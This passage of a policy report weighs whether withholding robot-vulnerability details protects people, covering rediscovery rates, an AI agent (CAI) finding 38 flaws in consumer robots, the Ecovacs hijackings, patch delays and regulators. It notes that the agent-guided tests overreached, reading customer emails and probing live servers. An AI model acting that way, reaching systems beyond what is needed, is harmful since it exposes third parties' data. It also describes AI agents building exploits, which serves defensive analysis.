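Robots have also hurt people without any attack. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a G1 copying human movements kicked and hurt an engineer. Xu told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Neither OECD nor Yicai attributes these events to an attacker. The events show that ordinary commercial robots can strike people hard enough to hurt them, which the attack experiments couldn't safely test.

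None of these accounts links an injury to a published attack. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025), an entry about the UniPwn disclosure, describes only potential harm. Such an injury could have gone unrecognized, because a hijacked robot that knocks somebody over may look like one that has malfunctioned, and an owner who restarts it may erase the evidence. To identify an attack, investigators would need the robot's logs and a reason to suspect one.

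The number of known cases may also be low because few capable robots work near the public. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a humanoid kept in a laboratory can hurt few people. The same flaw would become more dangerous if the manufacturer sold the robot to hospitals and shops, even if nobody published anything more about it.

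## Whether withholding keeps a method from attackers

Leaving a dangerous detail out of a paper protects people only until attackers get it some other way. They might find the same flaw on their own, rebuild the attack from the pattern the paper describes, or have an AI system do either for them.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured independent discovery in ordinary software. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer. According to Federal Times, the collection held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and 40% of them were still unknown to the public. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that somebody else independently discovers and discloses in a given period.

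Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about which flaws the US government should keep secret, puts that rate at 5.7% over a year and less than 1% over the first 90 days. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, but The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer. Severe flaws didn't have shorter lives than minor ones, so an author can't use a flaw's severity to predict how long it will stay secret.

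Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate by a different method. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious, reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party reported it before it became public. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws, including 195 of 1,798 in Chrome (10.8%) and 77 of 352 in Android (21.9%). In those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The method may partly explain that early cluster, because counting stopped once a flaw was public.

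Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the studies to their data and methods. Popular products with bug bounties attract many people who hunt for similar flaws, while RAND studied a private stock. Neither study includes attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody, so both may understate the danger. Flashpoint, a security company, thought RAND's rate was far too low and objected that nobody could check it because the data were closed. Still, even in Android, nearly four in five flaws had no known second finder before they became public. In software that experts have searched thoroughly, withholding a flaw for 90 days probably keeps it from attackers most of the time.

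### Why robots may be different

A second person will find a flaw only if they look for it and have the skill to find it. Many skilled people search Chrome for flaws, but the ones that remain are hard to find. Few people look for flaws in robots, but those who do can often find one quickly, as Laflamme and Ruikai did within two days of buying a Go2.

The flaws are also predictable. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company tested more than a dozen robots in 2017 and found network services that anyone could use, unencrypted messages, and updates that the robots installed without checking who made them. Nine years later, the company helped test three consumer robots and found the same classes of flaw. Anyone who read the 2017 research knows what to try first on a new robot, so withholding the pattern of such a flaw hides very little.

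Several teams can also suddenly start examining the same system. Herr and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that went unnoticed for three years before two groups found it within days of each other. Several teams also examined Unitree's robots within a short time. DARKNAVY's researchers described a flaw in the company's cloud service in December 2025, and Laflamme found one there in May 2026. The public descriptions don't show whether it was the same flaw, but two capable teams were evidently searching the same service within half a year.

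RAND's 5.7% should therefore not reassure someone who has found a missing login check on a best-selling robot. The rediscovery rate could be lower than RAND's for an obscure machine, because nobody else has bought one to examine.

### What ready-made exploit code adds

Neither collision rate applies once an author has published the pattern, because attackers know roughly where to look, though they still have to build the attack. In RAND's data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a fully working exploit, according to Federal Times. That is a rough estimate of the time a professional would save by downloading the code. An amateur would save more time, and might never finish the exploit without the code.

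In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied security flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Exploit code was public for 12.8% of them. Attackers used about 5% of all the flaws, and about half of those had public code. These figures imply that attackers used roughly 20% of the flaws with public code and about 3% of the rest.

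That sevenfold difference doesn't prove that publishing code causes attacks. Researchers tend to write exploits for important flaws in popular products, and criminals prefer the same flaws. Some of the code may also have appeared after the attacks started. About half of the exploited flaws had no public code, so attackers often managed without it.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to compare attacks before and after software flaws became public. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This is strong evidence that publication can attract attackers, but it can't show how much of the rise came from exploit code rather than from the description, the news coverage or a patch that attackers could study.

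Neither study covered robots. Criminals attack ordinary computers in huge numbers because it pays, but a lawnmower holds little worth stealing, so a robot exploit might attract far fewer people. However, someone with a grudge against a neighbour needs to hijack only one machine. They are also less likely than a professional criminal to be able to write an exploit, so ready-made code could matter more to them.

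AI systems may reduce that difference in skill. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention AI frameworks that rebuild working exploits from published flaws for an average of $2.77 each, but they cite no source. The figure matches the one in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), in which Saad Ullah and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce 841 recorded flaws. The agents reproduced 428, about half. They could rebuild the vulnerable software from public source code and test their attempts on it. A robot's firmware is usually secret and the attacker needs a robot to test on, so the same job would probably cost more and fail more often.

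### An AI agent and three consumer robots

*Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (March 2026), the paper in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues quote that price, is the most direct test of whether AI can find robot flaws without a published description. The researchers used CAI, an open-source program from Alias Robotics in which an AI agent carries out security tests. They tested Hookii's Neomow lawnmower, Hypershell's X exoskeleton, whose motors help the wearer walk, and HOBOT's S7 Pro window cleaner, which holds itself to the glass by suction.

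For each robot, CAI received only the product name and access to the machine. The researchers didn't collect manuals or earlier research for it. CAI looked for the robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, developed and tried exploits.

The paper reports 38 vulnerabilities, with 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. CAI used one lawnmower to reach a company server, through which it could have sent commands to 267 other lawnmowers. A stranger within radio range could send commands to the exoskeleton's motors. The researchers concluded that a stranger could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was attached to the glass, though they don't report making one fall.

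The total of 38 overstates the number of confirmed security flaws. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came from reading the app's code, and nobody confirmed them with a working exploit. The researchers inferred one window-cleaner flaw from a chip's usual settings, and saw another once but couldn't reproduce it. Two more entries concern data-protection law. Excluding these six leaves 32 at most, which is still a lot for three products. The researchers also assigned the severity ratings themselves, and classed 30 of the 38 as high or critical.

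A human operator guided each assessment and intervened for safety when the tests reached the manufacturers' servers. The paper doesn't report how often the operator corrected CAI or suggested what to try next, so readers can't tell how much of the work the AI did alone. It also describes CAI's role differently in the abstract, where discovery happens "in an automated manner", and in the discussion, where CAI "helped identify" the flaws.

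The operator's skill matters as much as the amount of help. The team included Mayoral-Vilches, who has hacked robots for years, and Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who broke into the Go2. An operator with that experience can tell when an agent is wasting time or has misread a result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to the latest AI tools can now do this work, but they didn't test a beginner, so they showed only that AI helps experts.

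The time savings are also uncertain. The assessments together took about seven hours, against an estimated 33 hours for human specialists, but neither figure comes from a controlled measurement. The paper mentions that a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. If the other two robots had each taken that team as long, the total would have been 15 hours, and CAI would have been about twice as fast, not nearly five times. Five hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that finding such flaws used to require months of specialised research.

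That human team's work may be the paper's most useful evidence about withholding. Two groups separately examined the same exoskeleton, one of them in an afternoon without CAI, and apparently found much the same problems. The paper doesn't list which findings overlapped, so nobody can calculate a collision rate from it. But the overlap suggests that, among people who look, the rate for basic flaws in a consumer robot could be far above the 5.7% in RAND's data.

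The companies behind the study benefit from alarming results. Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's security company, received European funding for a defensive product that the paper discusses. Lucas Apa, a co-author, works for IOActive, which sells security assessments and ends its account of the study by inviting readers to get in touch. These interests are a reason to be careful with the claims about speed and about what beginners can do, but they are little reason to doubt that login checks are missing, since an outsider can easily verify that.

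### How the researchers disclosed the flaws

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they reported every vulnerability to the manufacturers before publication. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The paper doesn't record how Hookii or HOBOT responded. It also gives no dates for the reports, so readers can't tell how long any of the companies had to act.

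The researchers also chose not to request CVE identifiers. They argue that the CVE system mainly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products repaired, and they point to a long backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database. The backlog was real, but it is a poor reason to leave these flaws out. A hospital or retailer that checks public records before buying an exoskeleton would find nothing from this study, when it could eventually have found even a delayed entry.

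The paper states that specific exploitation details are "withheld pending patches", but it prints many operational details, including some that would help a reader attack machines that may still be vulnerable. The condition is also odd for Hypershell, which had refused to take any reports. An author who makes release depend on a patch should say what happens if the patch never comes.

The tests went further than necessary. The researchers counted other people's lawnmowers on Hookii's live server and retrieved the 20 most recent messages from a Hypershell support mailbox that held roughly 3,300. They could have shown the mailbox was exposed without opening customers' emails. Someone following an AI agent through a company's systems can easily reach parts of them that nobody planned to enter, so a team should set limits before starting the agent.

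### The Ecovacs hijackings

Criminal use of robot flaws would be better evidence than any laboratory test. The clearest known case involves the Ecovacs Deebot X2, a robot vacuum with a camera and a speaker. On 24 May 2024, someone took control of one in Daniel Swenson's home in Minnesota and shouted racial slurs through it. The same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes a third hijacking five days later in El Paso, Texas. Both articles rely on reporting by ABC News in Australia, so they don't independently confirm each other.

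Some research on Ecovacs robots was already public. Giese and braelynn presented their findings in *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg on 27 December 2023 (date from TheTVDB's 2025 catalogue entry for the recording). They revealed a separate Bluetooth attack at DEF CON the following August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | The researchers present Ecovacs flaws in Hamburg, including a way around a PIN |
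| 24 May 2024 | Hijackings in Minnesota and Los Angeles |
| 29 May 2024 | Hijacking in El Paso |
| August 2024 | The researchers present the Bluetooth attack |
| 23 January 2025 | A CVE record that cites the Hamburg slides appears |

The Bluetooth attack is an unlikely explanation for the three vacuum hijackings. It wasn't public in May, and heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* gives its range as about 100 metres, but the vacuums were in three different states.

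Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites. After an internal investigation at the end of May, the company said it had found no evidence that anybody had obtained customers' passwords by breaching its own systems, according to Deccan Herald. Credential stuffing could explain how the hijacker got into the accounts, but Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* points out that a correct password should not have been enough to use the camera or remote controls, because a four-digit PIN protected them. Giese and braelynn had shown how to bypass that PIN five months earlier.

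The hijacker most likely combined reused passwords with some way to get past the PIN. Nobody has shown that they learned how from the talk. They might have guessed the PINs, which have only 10,000 possible values, or discovered the same weakness on their own. Ecovacs's server records might show which happened, but the published accounts don't.

The case therefore can't show whether withholding works. Leaving out the method might have protected three families, or at least delayed the attacks, if the hijacker watched the talk, but it would have made no difference if the hijacker found another way in. The researchers had no control over the stolen passwords.

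The last date in the table is for GCVE's *CVE-2024-12079* (2025), which concerns a different flaw from the same research, in the PIN that protects Ecovacs lawnmowers from theft. It appeared almost 13 months after the talk it cites. Anyone who relied on that record for a warning would have learned of the flaw long after people who followed hacker conferences.

### How much delay an author can expect

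For an easy flaw, such as a missing login check or a secret shared by every unit, withholding the details probably delays a capable attacker by hours or days. The attacker needs the robot and some idea of how to test it. An AI agent reduces how much the attacker needs to know about testing, though the 2026 study doesn't show by how much for a beginner. Withholding still deters people who wouldn't make that effort, which may include most impulsive attackers, but the people most likely to cause serious trouble may already have the robot and know how to test it.

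Judging by RAND's data, a difficult flaw is unlikely to be discovered a second time within 90 days if nobody has published the pattern, at least when few people are searching. Once the pattern is public, an attacker only has to build the attack. DARKNAVY took two weeks on the G1's control software, and RAND's median time to build an exploit was 22 days. An author who publishes the pattern but withholds the code can therefore expect a few weeks' protection from determined experts, and perhaps years from everybody else. AI is likely to shorten both periods, and the software studies from 2017 predate the tools that would do so.

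Those few weeks help if owners can use them to protect their robots. A hospital can switch off a robot's radio in an afternoon, but a firmware repair may take much longer than the delay. For a flaw that the manufacturer can't repair, such as the G1's radio flaw, withholding the method won't keep it from experts for the life of the robot, but it can still keep the attack from people who can't build it themselves.

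If an AI system can easily rebuild a withheld attack, publishing the details would add little for anybody competent, because an independent laboratory could rebuild the attack just as easily to check a repair. This counters the argument, sometimes made by supporters of full publication, that withholding is pointless when attacks are easy to rebuild.

### Measurements that would help

Robotics could repeat the study by Herr and colleagues. Manufacturers and the organisations that issue CVE numbers already receive reports of flaws, and could publish how many describe a flaw that somebody else has reported, with the dates, without revealing the flaws themselves. They should count flaws that are easy to find separately from those that are difficult, since an average would mislead researchers who find either kind.

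It would miss attackers who never report anything, so somebody also needs to measure how quickly people can rebuild an attack. The experiment suggested earlier, in which one group receives the pattern and another the full detail, could include a third group that receives only the robot's name. Each group would contain beginners and experts, some working with an AI agent and some without. The organisers should use flaws that manufacturers have already repaired, run the tests on isolated robots with the old firmware, and record every hint a human gives the agent. They should also choose flaws whose details have never been public, because otherwise the agent may remember the answer.

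The hardest thing to measure is whether real attackers change their behaviour when exploit code is published. A coordinator could publish the pattern for a set of repaired flaws of similar difficulty, then release exploit code immediately for some, chosen at random, and 90 days later for the rest. Decoy servers that imitate vulnerable robots would record the attacks on each flaw. If both groups attracted about the same number of attacks, withholding code would have little effect on attacks over the internet. The result would be much weaker evidence about Bluetooth flaws, because the decoys couldn't detect an attacker standing outside a house with a phone.

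## Whether a robot flaw can be repaired in time, and who must be told

Withholding an attack method for a few weeks protects people only if someone uses that time to repair the robots or keep people away from them. Disclosure deadlines for software are based on the assumption that a company can write a fix fairly quickly and that users will receive it soon afterwards. A fix may take months to reach robots, and a flaw in the model may never be fixed.

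### Three kinds of repair

The table compares flaws in an ordinary web service, a robot's own software, and the model that decides what the robot does.

| | Web service | Robot's software | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The company that runs the service | The manufacturer, sometimes only after a supplier repairs a component | The company that trained the model, though the robot's manufacturer can add limits around it |
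| How a fix reaches the machine | The company changes its servers and every user has the fix at once | Often the owner or a technician installs an update on each robot | At once if the model runs on a server, otherwise through an update |
| Safety re-testing | Seldom needed | Needed if the update could affect movement, force or stopping | Needed after any retraining, which can change unrelated behaviour |
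| Service life | The company replaces the code continually | A few years for a vacuum, often more than ten for a factory arm | The developer may retire the model while the robot is still in use |
| What users can do meanwhile | Change a password or stop using the service | Switch off the radio, isolate the network or unplug the robot | Keep people out of reach, and limit the robot's tasks and who can give it orders |
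| Harm if it fails | Stolen data, lost money or an outage | The same, and possibly an injury | Possibly an injury, even without an intruder |

A single robot can have all three kinds of flaw. The flaw affecting SharkNinja's vacuums was on its servers, so the company could repair it without involving the owners, much as it would repair a web service.

TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a recent flaw in PolyScope 5, software from the factory-arm maker Universal Robots. The flaw let anyone who could reach a certain network service take over the arm's controller, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported it through CISA and CERT/CC, and Universal Robots released a repaired version, 5.25.1. The case went well by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but a factory's arms remain vulnerable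 until it installs the update.

A factory may have good reasons to delay installing a repair. Its robot arm is usually part of a larger installation, with a gripper, a conveyor and perhaps a fence, and whoever assessed the installation's safety assumed that the arm stops within a certain distance. If an update might change that distance, a technician has to halt production and measure it again. Many security repairs don't affect how the arm moves, though, and a manufacturer that keeps the safety functions on a separate controller can update everything else without repeating that measurement.

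From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that malicious interference with a machine's controls not lead to a dangerous situation, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. The regulation also requires a new safety assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that adds a hazard or increases a risk. A manufacturer's own security update should normally fall outside that definition, but a repair by an owner who breaks into the robot might not.

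A robot with a long service life can outlast the company that made one of its parts. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes the security company Forescout's study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let industrial equipment, medical devices and other products communicate over a network. Researchers working with Claude models confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. Some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to repair them. Where a vendor exists, the repair still has to pass from the component's developer to each manufacturer and then to each owner. Siemens had identified three affected lines of building controllers, while other manufacturers were still checking.

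Forescout spent at most about $2,300 running the models, not counting the cost of building the system and roughly 80 hours of validation. AI has made such flaws much cheaper to find, but repairing them can still require sending a technician to each machine.

A developer can repair a model by retraining it, but customers may have already trained their own copies of an open model for particular tasks, and those copies don't improve when the original does. Retraining can also change how a robot does ordinary tasks, such as gripping a cup, so the manufacturer has to retest those as well as the dangerous one. Failure-First points out that several companies supply such models through different routes, so there is no single vendor to notify. The quickest remedy is often a speed limit or a forbidden zone enforced outside the model, but this requires a software update, with the delays described in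 the middle column.

Ordinary software often isn't repaired promptly either. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws had been open for more than 90 days.

That figure makes repairs look slower than they are, because a count of open flaws leaves out those already closed. Suppose a firm finds ten flaws a month, repairs nine within a week and never repairs the tenth. After three years it will have about 38 open flaws, and 33 of them (87%) will be more than 90 days old. Detectify's data show that firms leave some serious flaws open for a long time, but not how long a typical repair takes.

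### What an unconfirmed fix means

The best available comparison between robots and other software comes from an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot-specific records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was an assessment, not a record of attacks. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network without logging in or waiting for the user to act. Across all 1,134 records the group assessed, only 8 required somebody to touch the hardware.

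The other 128 records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, but this does not show that half of all robot flaws remain open. The manufacturer may have done nothing, repaired the flaw without announcing it, or released an update that nobody outside the company has checked, as Unitree did after UniBLEed. Somebody may also have repaired the flaw after the record was last edited. Even a "confirmed" fix shows only that a repair exists, and owners may not have installed it.

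The gap between 49.8% for robots and 90% for AI software probably exaggerates the difference in repair rates. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can find repairs in the public code, whereas robot firmware is usually secret. The 90% figure also probably covers ordinary programming errors in the software around AI models, not the models' own behaviour, so it is no reason to expect a quick repair for a planner that accepts dangerous orders.

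It would be more useful to know how many of the 81 safety-relevant flaws lack a confirmed fix. If they resemble the rest, the answer is about 41, but the reported figures are consistent with any number from none to all 81. The source also has a commercial interest, because VicOne, which sells robot security, helped build the database. The community's event, the Robotic Hacking Village, is organised by the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7, according to its own description.

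It can be hard to establish whether a fix exists, as with Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) disclosed three flaws on 17 October 2025. The most serious let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot, which accepts remote connections over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi. On 27 July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) disclosed three more flaws, in the controller app. In both notices, INCIBE stated that no solution had been reported.

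Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated that statement about the later flaws on 4 December, but gave no sign that anybody had asked Ghost Robotics again. The robots may have been repaired since July. The notices also omit the date the researchers first contacted the company, so readers can't judge whether it had reasonable time to respond. An operator should treat the robot as vulnerable until Ghost Robotics names a repaired version, and preferably until somebody outside the company has tested that version.

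The public CVE record for one of the July flaws repeats that no solution has been reported, but INCIBE labeled the record's only link "patch", even though it leads back to the same notice. An automated count that relied on such labels would wrongly treat the flaw as fixed.

Even an official notice about a genuine fix can mislead owners. In September 2026, CISA told owners of two Eufy robot vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later. 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026) reports that CISA corrected both numbers on 27 October, to 1.4.6 for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro. For more than three weeks, an owner whose X10 Pro ran version 3.1.20, for example, would have concluded that it was safe. Researchers who check a repair can help prevent such mistakes by publishing the exact version they tested.

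### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Supporters of deadlines believe that manufacturers fix flaws faster when they expect publication. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* makes this argument for the company's own 90-day limit and claims that most robot vendors completely ignore security flaws, but it does not measure the effect of deadlines.

Economists have measured how disclosure affects the patching of ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and another vulnerability database. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that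 kept their code secret.

This is fairly good evidence that publicity leads software companies to release patches sooner, but the study didn't measure when users installed them. The vendors in the study could also send customers a patch over the internet without checking whether it would make a machine hit somebody. A robot manufacturer under the same pressure might announce a repair sooner without finishing it sooner, as Unitree seems to have done after UniPwn. No comparable study exists for robots, but the new database could support one if its editors recorded the dates of each flaw's report, publication and first confirmed fix.

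Patches can also attract attackers. In a 2006 study of decoy computers, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, then gradually declined. Attackers apparently learned about the flaw from the patch. The risk is greater for robots if their owners take longer than computer owners to install updates.

### Counting exposed robots

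In an invented example, a manufacturer has sold 1,000 robots with the same flaw and releases a fix 60 days after a researcher reports it. Owners then update half of the remaining unpatched robots every 30 days. This leaves 500 robots vulnerable 90 days after the report and 250 after 120 days.

A robot counts as exposed on any day when it is unpatched and attackers have a working attack. One robot exposed for one day is a robot-day. If attackers get the attack on day T, at or after the release of the fix, total exposure from then on is

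exposure = 1,000 × 2^(−(T − 60)/30) × 30/ln 2

The first part is the number of robots still unpatched on day T. The last part is their average wait for an update, about 43 days.

If the author publishes on day 90 with working code, exposure is about 21,600 robot-days. If the author withholds the code and attackers need 30 days to rebuild the attack, exposure falls by half, to about 10,800 robot-days, because half of the remaining robots are updated in that time.

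The 30 days may be optimistic. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a campaign against PaperCut print servers in August 2026. It began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. Google's researchers also found a system on a criminal's server that compares software before and after a patch, works out the flaw, and writes and launches an attack. If such a system worked on the robot's firmware, attackers could work out the flaw from a patch without waiting for the author to publish. The table shows how the example would change with four days instead of 30.

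| When attackers have a working attack | Robots still unpatched | Exposed robot-days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 64, by studying the fix | 912 | 39,500 |
| Day 90, from published code | 500 | 21,600 |
| Day 94, by rebuilding the attack from the pattern in four days | 456 | 19,700 |
| Day 120, by rebuilding it in 30 days | 250 | 10,800 |

With a four-day delay, withholding the code reduces exposure by only about 9%. However, print servers are a poor guide to humanoid robots, because criminals can obtain the server software and attack thousands of copies over the internet.

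The example also assumes that nobody else finds the flaw before day 90, that every owner eventually updates, and that publication doesn't change how quickly they update. If 100 owners never install the fix, their robots add 36,500 robot-days in the first year after attackers learn the attack, which is more than the whole total for publication with code. In that case, tracking down those 100 robots would do more good than debating whether to publish the code.

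Publication might also prompt owners to update faster. If news of the flaw made them update half of the remaining robots every 15 days instead of every 30, publishing with code on day 90 would lead to about 10,800 robot-days of exposure, the same as withholding the code while owners updated at the slower pace. Supporters of full publication could reasonably cite this, but owners respond to the warning, which doesn't have to contain code. If the author warned owners prominently and withheld the code, and attackers needed 30 days to rebuild it, exposure would fall to about 2,700 robot-days.

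If there is no fix, all 1,000 robots stay vulnerable, so making attackers wait 30 days prevents 30,000 robot-days of exposure. After that, exposure grows by 1,000 robot-days each day, whatever the author withheld. Over ten years of service it would reach about 3.6 million robot-days, and the delay would have prevented less than 1% of the total. Withholding code prevents more exposure if some attackers never manage to rebuild the attack, which is the main reason to keep withholding it when nobody can repair the flaw.

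A warning prevents more exposure the longer the robots stay in use. If 300 owners respond by switching off the vulnerable radio, they prevent 300 robot-days of exposure every day. After 100 days, the warning has prevented 30,000 robot-days of exposure, as much as the delay did.

Robot-days measure how many robots are exposed to a flaw and for how long, not how badly the flaw could injure someone. A thousand vacuums exposed for a month are less dangerous than one exposed factory arm beside a worker, so anyone using robot-days to make a decision should count robots separately by where they work.

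### Who needs to hear besides the manufacturer

The manufacturer often doesn't know where its robots are. Many industrial robots reach a factory through an integrator, a company that combines the arm with other equipment and programs it for the job. Universal Robots addressed its notice about the PolyScope flaw to integrators as well as customers. Its warning that "security of your network is essential to security of your robot" was practical advice, since an attacker had to reach the arm over the network and the vulnerable service had to be switched on. An integrator can check both conditions, and may know about arms that have changed owners.

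The operator, meaning the factory, hospital or university that runs the robot, can do the most to protect people before a fix exists, because it can immediately take the robot off the network or stop using it. A researcher usually can't find every operator, but should ask the manufacturer during the embargo whether it has warned them. If no fix is coming for a serious flaw, the researcher or a coordinator should contact the largest operators directly. A leak becomes more likely as more people know about the flaw, so these early warnings should include what to switch off but not how the attack works.

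Workers' interests differ from their employer's, because workers would be injured while the employer would lose production. Failure-First argues that researchers owe findings to workers' safety representatives as well as to vendors and regulators, and that current practice in AI safety leaves those representatives out. Its example is Australian mining, where more than 1,800 driverless haul trucks operate. Those trucks use older kinds of software, but Failure-First expects models like VLAs to enter the industry within two to five years. It also says briefings on these findings should be written for occupational safety specialists, not only AI researchers.

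This is the project's ethical judgement, not an established duty, though a sensible one. A safety representative may know that people regularly step inside the fence to clear a jam. The manufacturer's instructions forbid this, so its risk assessment leaves it out. During the embargo, the representative doesn't need the exploit, only to know that the arm could move unexpectedly, how far it can reach and which switch cuts its power. Workers should learn the reason for the precaution no later than the public does.

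Patients are harder to inform and often can't protect themselves. Someone recovering from surgery can't jump out of the way of a delivery robot, so telling that person about a flaw in its radio mostly causes worry. The hospital should protect them by removing the robot or sending a member of staff with it. But a patient who depends on a machine, such as a powered exoskeleton, needs to hear about the flaw to weigh the chance of an attack against losing the ability to walk.

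### What the Jeep recall added

Cars and medical devices already have regulators that treat a security flaw as a safety problem. In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They demonstrated the flaw recklessly, by disabling the transmission and leaving him slowing down in traffic.

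The two men had been sharing their research with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months. On 16 July the company released a repair, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Wired published its article on 21 July. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked the route the attack used, which protected even cars whose owners had not installed the repair.

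Unlike a voluntary update, the recall required the company under American law to notify owners by mail, repair the vehicles free of charge and report regularly on how many it had repaired. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked. It also looked into whether other carmakers had bought vulnerable units from the same supplier, which Miller and Valasek could not easily have determined themselves, and found no sign that those carmakers had the same problem.

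Fiat Chrysler's recall followed three days of alarming publicity, so the case doesn't show that the regulator, NHTSA, made the company act faster. NHTSA contributed more clearly afterwards, by counting the repaired cars once newspapers had lost interest.

Miller and Valasek planned to publish much of their code that August. According to Wired, they would leave out the part that rewrote the firmware of one of the car's chips, a step that had taken them months to work out. They withheld operational detail for much the same reason as today's robot researchers, but they could also expect a regulator to follow up on the repair while other people tried to rebuild the missing code.

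### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in separating the warning from the repair. Its 2016 guidance on security flaws in medical devices already on the market lets manufacturers skip the formal report on a serious flaw if they meet certain conditions. They must tell customers about the flaw and any temporary protection within 30 days of learning of it, and distribute a tested fix within 60 days. The flaw must not have caused any deaths or serious injuries, and the manufacturer must belong to an organisation that shares information about such flaws. Hospitals may therefore get a warning a month before the fix, which the usual software embargo would tend to prevent.

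When no fix is coming, the FDA can recommend that hospitals stop using the device. In July 2015 it strongly encouraged them to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could change the dose. Hospira had already stopped selling the pump. The FDA knew of no attack on a patient, but it still published the warning and instructions for disconnecting pumps that a hospital could not replace immediately.

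A repair may itself need a warning, as a pacemaker case from 2017 shows. The FDA approved new firmware for about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, roughly 0.003% of devices could stop working altogether, or about 14 if every patient had the update. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and didn't recommend removing the devices.

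Publishing a failure rate would be useful for any robot that supports a person's weight or works close to people, though nobody should expect a robot vacuum to get as much attention. An owner deciding whether to update a humanoid needs to know how often the update causes falls.

Most robots have no regulator equivalent to the FDA. A hospital's delivery robot or a university's humanoid probably falls outside the rules for medical devices and cars. In the United States, CISA can publish a warning about a flaw in either robot but can't order a recall. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household products, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can inspect workplaces, but neither has a procedure for security flaws as developed as the FDA's. A researcher who finds a flaw that could seriously injure someone should still tell whichever of these agencies covers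 the robot, particularly if the manufacturer has refused to repair it.

### What people near a robot can do with a warning

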